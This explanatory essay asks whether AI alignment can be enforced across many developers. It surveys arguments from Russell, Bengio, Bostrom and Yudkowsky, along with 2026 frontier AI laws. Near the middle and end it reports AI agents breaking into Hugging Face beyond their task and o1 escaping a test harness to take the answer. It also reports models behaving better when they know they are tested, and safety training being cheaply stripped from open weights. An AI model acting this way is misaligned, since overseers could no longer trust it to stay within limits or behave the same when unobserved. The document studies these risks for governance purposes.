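# Can value alignment be enforced when many independent developers build AI?

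## Why a safe design method does not bind every developer

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Most of this research asks how to build one such system. But many companies, governments and individuals build AI independently, so if one of them finds a method that works, what makes the others use it? One powerful system from a careless or hostile developer could do great harm even if every other system behaves well. A developer here is anyone who trains an AI model or changes an existing one, from a large laboratory to one person with a downloaded model.

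### Training, weights and alignment

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can write, translate and program, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks.

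Training an AI model produces a file of weights, which for a large model can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet; their models are called closed. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, but usually withhold the training data and code. Adapting a published model costs far less than making one. Techniques that adjust only a small part of the network can fit a general-purpose model to a special task within hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation.

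Nobody yet has an aligned design method, a way of building AI that reliably makes the system act on intended human values. Developers currently rely on partial substitutes, several of which appear in Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, written principles replace some of the human judging. Großmann doubts that anyone can complete the method, because people disagree about values and change them, and no general procedure can certify a complex system for every situation it will meet. Enforcement is still worth examining, because a rule that nobody could enforce even with a perfect method will be no easier to enforce with an imperfect one.

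### A recipe binds those who choose to follow it

Publishing a safe design method shows developers how to build AI safely, but they can still use unsafe methods.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the "Dr. Evil" problem, a label also used in Psych of Tech's *Interview with Stuart Russell*. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes machines that learn what people want and defer to them. In the tenth chapter, he supposes that the proposal succeeds and that software must fit approved design templates before anyone may sell it. He then imagines a villain planning to take over the world. Russell writes that software companies might find such regulation painful, but the villain would find it intolerable. Criminals, terrorists and rogue states would have a motive to evade limits on the design of intelligent machines so that they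 could use the machines to control weapons or plan crimes.

Russell's main fear is that a plotter who gives a badly designed system hostile goals and access to weapons may lose control of it, and that the result could be worse than anything the plotter intended. He still sees a point in regulation, since societies keep their laws against murder even though murderers break them. But he thinks the world would face a serious policing problem and is already losing a similar one with cybercrime, which by an estimate he cites has over two billion victims and costs around $600 billion a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have suggested using beneficial AI systems to find and destroy malicious ones. Russell would use whatever tools exist, but he takes little comfort in the idea of people sheltering while superintelligent machines fight, and would rather stop malicious systems from being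 built. As a first step he suggests a coordinated international campaign against cybercrime, with a wider Budapest Convention (the existing treaty on the subject), and a general understanding that building uncontrolled AI is as suicidal as creating a pandemic germ. This remedy is weak for the problem he describes, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and because he models the remedy on cybercrime enforcement, where by his own account the police are behind.

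Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, identified the same gap a few years later. He wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if researchers knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, "it is not clear how to prevent potentially rogue AIs from also being built". He defines a rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large part of humanity. Bengio argues that once the recipe for such a system is public, one or a few people who want mass death are enough to build it. Such people have always existed, but they have lacked the means. A nuclear weapon requires huge capital and expertise, and it destroys only one city or region. A public recipe and cheap hardware would remove that obstacle, though Bengio added that the systems of the time were not yet capable enough.

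### Malicious, careless and pressed by competition

Developers can fail to use a safe method for different reasons. A malicious developer wants to do harm and sees the method as an obstacle. A careless one means well but does not know the method, applies it badly or underestimates the danger. A developer under competitive pressure knows the method but skips it because using it would mean giving up time or performance that a rival is keeping. Bengio describes all three, and his examples of competitive pressure are companies fighting for market share and armed forces preparing for cyberwar, both of which may find that more autonomy makes a system stronger.

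The right policy depends on why a developer doesn't use the safe method. Good tools and clear instructions would persuade many careless developers to adopt it. A company under pressure needs assurance that its competitors face the same burden, which a law can give. Neither measure does much to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

The type of failure also varies. Misalignment means that a system pursues ends its developer did not intend. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, used the word for a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Großmann recounts that the agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task but continued anyway. Misuse means that a person does harm with a system that works as intended. Großmann describes a hypothetical small hacking group that encounters an unfamiliar type of software. An aligned assistant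 explains the software's architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each request looks acceptable by itself, but together the answers make a break-in feasible.

One developer can cause both misuse and misalignment. The failed plot Russell describes begins as misuse and ends as misalignment, when the machine escapes the villain's control. A malicious developer also doesn't have to train a model from scratch. Großmann cites 2026 research which found that removing safety training from open-weight models is relatively easy compared with increasing their knowledge of biology. Even if a laboratory follows the method, someone else may therefore undo its work after it publishes the model.

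### How small risks add up

Suppose that each of *n* developers has the same chance *p* of building an unsafe system over some period. Any one of them avoids doing so with probability 1 − *p*. If their results are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one unsafe build is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance for each developer | 10 developers | 100 developers | 1,000 developers |
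|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |

If each developer independently has a 1% chance of building an unsafe AI, then with 69 developers it is more likely than not that at least one will. To keep the total risk at 1% with a hundred developers, each one's chance could be no higher than about 1 in 10,000. If a method makes every developer ten times safer but the number of developers grows tenfold, the total risk stays about the same.

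The formula assumes that developers are independent and share the same value of *p*, but real developers meet neither assumption. If a hundred of them copied the same method with the same hidden flaw, the chance of any failure would stay near 1%, but all hundred would fail together. Developers also differ in how likely they are to build an unsafe system, and for a given average, unequal chances raise the chance of at least one failure. For example, if ninety-nine developers are perfect and one is certain to build an unsafe system, the average is still 1%, but an unsafe build is certain.

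The formula also assumes that every developer can do equal harm. A student who retrains a small model counts as much as a laboratory with the most capable system in existence. If only ten of a hundred developers have models that could cause a catastrophe, *n* should be ten. The formula also gives only the chance of an unsafe build, which leads to disaster only if the defences around it fail. Policy can therefore lower *n* by restricting who builds, lower *p* by setting rules for how they build, and reduce the damage from each failure by improving society's defences.

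### What needs everyone, and what one group can do

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted AI safety strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majority strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs one group with enough will, talent and money to complete a specific task. Yudkowsky rejected unanimous strategies as unworkable and thought majority strategies might work if their supporters had decades to work on them. He usually preferred local strategies because he thought that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but changing global politics is much harder.

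How many developers must follow a safe design method depends on what the technology can do. A majority is enough if the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself and many friendly systems can protect people from a few hostile ones. Yudkowsky thought imperfect laws could work under those conditions, even if some people broke them. Such laws might require researchers to report their safety strategies or penalise those whose systems cause damage. One group would be enough if a single friendly system, together with human institutions, could hold off any number of hostile ones.

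Yudkowsky expected a harder case, in which the first system to pass some threshold of intelligence determines the outcome for everyone. One group would then have to get the design right on the first attempt, before anyone else built to a lower standard. In the worst case, a single AI can destroy humanity despite all defenders, and no AI is strong enough to stop people from building more, so *n* in the last section's calculation grows without limit. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs will turn up if the dealing continues.

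If an AI system has less than overwhelming power, the damage that one hostile developer can do with it depends partly on human choices about vaccines, software repairs and emergency planning. Yudkowsky's chapter therefore goes too far, for such systems, in treating the power of a lone defector as a fact of nature that people cannot change.

### The four steps of enforcement

To enforce a rule on developers, someone must state it, detect who breaks it, stop them in time and punish them. A method for designing aligned AI helps most with stating the rule. When Russell wrote, a law requiring AI to be safe and controllable would have had no force, because those words had no precise meaning and no known engineering method could satisfy them. A working method would give legislators something definite to require.

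Detecting who breaks the rule is a separate problem. Nuclear weapons inspectors can search for enriched uranium and the plants that make it, whereas the raw materials of AI, as Yudkowsky observed, are already everywhere. This difference is smaller for a company that trains a leading model from scratch, because inspectors can look for the large data centres it needs, but it remains for a person who quietly retrains a published model.

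Ordinary criminal law relies heavily on punishing people after they break it. A state can tolerate this for murder, because the law deters most people and the police catch many of the rest. But if one violation can kill millions, a conviction comes too late to help the victims, so the law has to prevent the violation. The threat of a penalty probably works best on a company with assets and a reputation to lose. It works less well on a careless developer who does not know that a violation is under way, and perhaps not at all on someone who expects to die in the catastrophe.

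### Who builds capable models in late 2026

Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* noted in August 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the leading American developers, keep their best models closed. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek lead in open weights. Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported in October that Meta had released Muse Spark Open to compete with them. Meta cited security and performance as its reasons for not publishing the stronger Muse Wonder, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The French company Mistral also released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (in effect, weights), in October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

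With that release, Amazon (2026) published scores for many of these models, given as the percentage of tasks solved. The first test below contains software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of Ergo's training. The second, DeepSWE, is a public coding test.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Amazon's internal test | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 85.3 | 71.3 |
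| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | closed | 80.8 | 71.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| Amazon | Ergo | open | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 58.6 | 77.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.3 | open | 44.3 | 69.5 |
| Mistral | Large 4 | open | 39.4 | 59.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | open | 28.1 | 56.6 |

The best open models match or beat the closed ones on the public test, but the closed models are well ahead on tasks that no developer could have prepared for. The second result is probably the better guide to performance on new work, although the tasks were drawn from Amazon's businesses and may favor Amazon's model.

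Together with Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, these companies make ten developers of capable models, and at 1% each the formula gives a total of about 10%. Nobody has counted the people who could modify the models that the open-weight companies publish. For now, hardware requirements prevent many people from doing so. The full Kimi K3.1 Pro file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed version is too large for a home graphics card, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reported that Ergo needs at least four GB300 processors, which are made for data centres. But Muse Spark Open, which has the lowest scores in the table above, runs on two desktop Macs.

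Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi's training to limit malicious use. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solves 81% of the problems on one of the company's hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The licence still lets anyone modify the model and pass it on. Amazon's licence allows the same, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. But once someone has the model on their own computer, Amazon has no direct way to see whether they follow the policy.

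## The case for binding developers by law and professional standards

A regulator can easily find Amazon, even though Amazon may have no way to watch the people who download Ergo. The ten companies that make today's capable models have offices, customers and assets, as drug companies and aircraft makers do. Governments require those two industries to show that a product is safe before they sell it, and supporters of AI regulation want the same for AI.

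### Russell's design templates

Russell contrasts software with medicines in *Human Compatible*. A drug company must show in clinical trials that a product is safe and beneficial before releasing it. The software industry, he writes, has no such rules, so a few programmers can release an upgrade that affects billions of people without anyone outside the company checking it first.

Russell's alternative depends on mathematical analysis and years of practical use first showing that his deferential machines are safe. Regulators could then write software design templates for different kinds of application. A company would have to make its product conform to a template before selling it or connecting it to the internet, just as app makers have to pass Apple's and Google's tests before their apps reach the stores. Companies could propose their own templates if they proved that the designs met the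 requirements for safety and controllability. Russell also proposes a system for reporting problems and correcting products that misbehave, professional codes of conduct, and changes to university courses so that new programmers learn the theorems and methods. He expects the industry to resist, and hopes that it will not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to change its mind.

The scheme has three advantages. The developer has to prove that a design is safe, so the public does not have to wait for someone to prove that it is dangerous. Experts would check the proof for each template once, and after that a simpler test of conformity might be enough for each product. The same templates would bind every competitor.

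But a clinical trial tests one fixed substance for a specific use, whereas people use general-purpose AI models for tasks their developers never tested. Anyone who has a model's weights can change it and give away copies, which an airliner's buyer cannot do. Russell's check also applies only when a system is sold or connected, so a company that used a powerful model internally on a closed network would not have to pass it.

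### Is there now a standard to enforce?

By 2019 the World Economic Forum had counted nearly three hundred efforts to write ethical principles for AI, but Russell admitted that governments still had no precise standard for controlling AI that they could enforce.

Governments have since passed laws that bind AI developers, but these laws contain no templates in Russell's sense. They specify documents, deadlines and procedures, and leave developers to decide much of what safety means. For example, under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (State of California, 2025), a large developer must write and publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, and breaks the law if it departs from that plan. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices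 and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims.

A prosecutor can therefore show that a company broke its promise, but has no agreed test for showing that a model is beyond control. The arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise little. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, defends compulsory disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's officials already want more than disclosure, and on 18 November 2026 the state proposed legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

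### What the main laws require

Most of these laws determine which models they cover by compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^23 operations; stricter duties from 10^25 | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | none | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
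| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Open weights | partial exemption below the stricter tier | no exemption | no exemption |
| Status in December 2026 | enforcement since August 2026 | in force since January 2026 | in force from 1 January 2027 |

The European Union's AI Act covers the widest range of models. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it meets the lower threshold and can generate language, or images or video from text. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models and adopt a copyright policy, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Providers of models already on the market before then have until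 August 2027 to comply.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission presumes this risk when training a model takes 10^25 operations, which it expects to cost tens of millions of euros, and it can add other models with an equivalent impact. Only a handful of companies make such models, and they must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and keep the models secure. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from the duties on documentation and on informing other companies, but under the text of Article 53 in *General-purpose AI models*, this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

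The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The fines, described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), are large enough to matter to any company. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

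The Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests are a preliminary step, well short of a fine or a ban.

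California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Any developer whose training run passes 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about a model on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from models they use internally. The last requirement covers private use, which Russell's templates would miss.

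Publishing weights counts as releasing a model, so open-weight companies have the same duties as closed ones. Smaller companies have far fewer duties. A laboratory with modest revenue can train a model above the threshold without publishing a safety plan, and it faces no fine under the Act if it fails to report an incident, because the penalties apply only to large developers. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. The fines are low even for large companies. A company with $500 million in annual revenue can be fined at most 0.2% of that revenue per violation, while the European maximum is at least 3%.

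New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act requires the same safety plans and transparency reports as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The State Senate's text of the Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must also register and pay for the office that supervises them. The state has opened the registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

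Legislators softened the Act before it became final. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they lowered fines and removed outside audits and whistleblower protection. A similar law in Illinois, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, does require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Congress could still override the states. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that in November one of the bill's sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. Until such a bill passes, the federal government relies mainly on export orders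 and a voluntary framework for testing models before release.

China has announced an AI law but has not yet passed one. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The announcement omits the details that matter most for comparison, including which developers the law will cover, what the penalties will be, and whether it will treat open weights differently.

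### Licences and ethics codes

Company rules depend on the people who write the software. Doctors and airline pilots who lose their licence also lose their livelihood, so they have a good reason to refuse a dangerous order. Programmers generally need no licence, and Russell does not propose one. California has begun to regulate AI auditors instead. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, and the governor has ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce their legal liability.

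Ethics codes are easier to introduce than licences. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted one in 1972 and requires its members to commit to ethical conduct. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, and told the rest that it was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

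Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

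With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of ten percentage points on one dilemma. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, and participants risked nothing by ignoring the code of ethics, whereas a professional body can threaten to expel a member. Several earlier studies in other fields did find fewer unethical decisions where a code was present. Still, this result does not support the hope that giving programmers a code of ethics will change what they build.

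Students may learn more from real cases than from a code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the test-evading software, but 12 of the other 44 would. Those 19 may already have been more interested in ethics, but the finding suggests that Russell's university courses should cover accidents and scandals as well as theorems.

### Protection for staff who report dangers

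McNamara and colleagues recount that Volkswagen's engineers objected to the software, but only to their managers and not to the authorities. The AI laws have the same problem, because a company's staff may know whether it followed its own safety plan long before a regulator does.

SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a serious danger or a violation to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion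 of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not be a covered employee, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's Act has no section on whistleblowers, while the EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests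 before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluation group, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public record does not show who is right, since a company can have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. But the case reveals a gap in California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not protect staff who disclose information to METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. If staff believe they could be fired for speaking frankly to an evaluator, evaluators will learn less and regulators will have less to verify.

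### Developers who move or hide

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar and colleagues object more generally that developers can avoid a country's rules by moving elsewhere or working in secret.

Medicines law regulates sales as well as factories, so a drug company that moves abroad still needs approval to sell its pills in Europe. The AI Act similarly applies to foreign providers that supply the European market, as 高 notes. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. A company that left California for a country without AI laws would therefore escape little unless it also gave up its customers in Europe and New York. Few would do that to avoid the current American laws, which mainly require paperwork. A law that forced developers to use a slower or weaker design would give them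 a much stronger reason to leave.

Regulators can't use control over sales to restrain a developer that sells nothing. If a foreign company with no American assets publishes its weights for free, New York's Attorney General may have a case against it but no obvious way to collect the fine, and people will keep the copies they downloaded. China's planned law could therefore matter a lot, because the Chinese government has direct authority over Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which American and European regulators mostly can't reach.

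Developers that hide their work are harder to regulate. California and New York require large companies to submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the companies write these summaries themselves, and a developer that conceals an entire training run will not submit one.

### Criminals who ignore the rules

Russell's comparison with the laws against murder is a good but incomplete reply to the objection that criminals will ignore any rule. Rules that only honest companies follow still cover developers who are careless or under competitive pressure. They can also limit what criminals obtain, because few could train a leading model and most would have to steal or download one. California and New York both require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

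Unlike laws against murder, which apply to everyone, SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to people who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Someone who downloads a published model and cheaply removes its safety training uses far fewer operations, and so has no duties under either Act. The police could still charge that person under ordinary criminal law for planning or carrying out an attack.

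## The case for restricting who can build powerful AI

Because laws like California's do little to stop criminals and people who modify downloaded models, some researchers want governments to prevent them from obtaining powerful AI. These researchers disagree about who, if anyone, should have it. Supporters of nonproliferation would let a limited number of supervised developers build it and deny it to everyone else. Supporters of a halt would stop all developers, including licensed ones, because they think nobody yet knows how to build it safely.

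### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom gave the most general argument for restriction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly by luck, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

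Bostrom's best-known example, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need plutonium or enriched uranium, which take a large industrial effort to produce. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed an easier route, such as passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then have destroyed a city with household materials. If one person in a million wanted to, that would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

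Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is roughly how the world works today: states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

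Bostrom doubts that anyone could halt technological development or remove every dangerous motive, so he concentrates on policing and governance. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a state would have to stop almost every attempt to build or use one, which might require watching everyone all the time. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. The world would also need effective global governance, since one country that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, and he warns that a tyrant could use the same systems.

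Powerful AI is easier to restrict than a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home would be. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a government could restrict it without monitoring people's homes. This is true only while the chips are necessary and the finished weights stay private.

### Keeping AI from terrorists and pariah states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for denying dangerous AI to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper proposes three measures, based on the methods states use to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists.

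**Compute security** means tracking advanced AI chips and preventing their smuggling. Chips are a good target for restriction because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and because compute largely determines what a model can do. The paper reports a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips remained at their recorded locations.

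**Information security** protects weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop both well-funded terrorists and employees who want to publish weights for ideological reasons. They do not try to stop a rival superpower's best spies, because that would take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They consider public release potentially far worse than theft by a superpower, because terrorists could also download the weights and nobody could undo the release. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

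**Safeguards**, which the paper calls "AI security", are meant to stop customers from misusing a model that a company runs on its own servers. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and watches for suspicious accounts. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Each layer has weaknesses, but an attacker has to get through all of them, and some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded.

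These safeguards work only while the weights stay private, so, as of late 2026, the proposed ban on publishing weights is the most important part of the plan. If only the United States and Europe observed the ban, the Chinese open-weight models would still be available to everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these measures to restrain a superpower, so they also rely on deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country came close to building a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks), its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project, first through spying and covert tampering, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Each country knows this and so has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are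 describing how states will behave, not calling for attacks. They also treat nonproliferation as temporary, since its main use is to give governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile medical equipment.

### The dangerous valley and the bad principal

Problems with alignment research itself are another argument for nonproliferation. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Improving alignment usually reduces risk, but the paper describes two situations in which it could increase it.

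Even a selfish developer won't release a very poorly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and releasing a very well aligned system does little harm. Between these extremes is a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but too dangerous for society, because the developer collects most of the profit while other people bear most of the risk.

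As a hypothetical example, suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and be worth $5 billion to society as a whole, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion and society $1 trillion. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 0.5%. At a 20% risk, the developer would not release the system. If researchers cut the risk to 5%, the developer releases it, and society faces an expected loss of $50 billion for a benefit of $5 billion.

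Guest and colleagues suggest that a regulator could close this gap by licensing releases and refusing those whose risk exceeds what society would accept. Governments could also limit how many developers can take the gamble, through better security for weights and controls on large computing clusters. Guest and colleagues go further than Hendrycks and colleagues, who would license chip sales but not AI developers, arguing that good practice changes every year and most agencies cannot keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer compulsory government testing, plus a rule that presumes a developer partly responsible if someone uses its model to do serious harm. But liability works poorly in the valley, because a company cannot pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Licensing also depends on the regulator's motives, since a government that fears losing to a rival may accept risks that its own citizens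 would refuse.

The "bad principal" problem arises when the person or organisation whose wishes an AI system follows has harmful aims. If a dictatorship wants to use AI for mass surveillance, better alignment makes the system more useful to it and less likely to backfire. Guest and colleagues would deny such developers large computing clusters, but think it matters more to keep them from getting the weights of models that others have trained. When they wrote, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas researchers had largely removed the safety features from published language models for a few hundred dollars on consumer hardware. Whoever does this becomes the model's new principal. Companies could still let the public use their models without releasing the weights.

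A working method for building aligned AI would strengthen the case for nonproliferation in one respect. Without it, Russell's villain might lose control of the machine. The method would remove that risk for the villain as well as for everyone else.

### Halting frontier development for everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, every human being will die, whether the developer is a terrorist or a careful, fully licensed laboratory. Automated training can leave a system with aims that nobody chose and nobody can read from the weights. In their view, a superintelligence with such aims would have no reason to keep people alive and could overpower them.

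Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* collects examples of systems that behaved in ways their makers did not want. In one hacking test, the server that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test software, broke into the program that hosted the test and took the answer from there. When xAI told its Grok chatbot not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The memo also cites research in which models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested.

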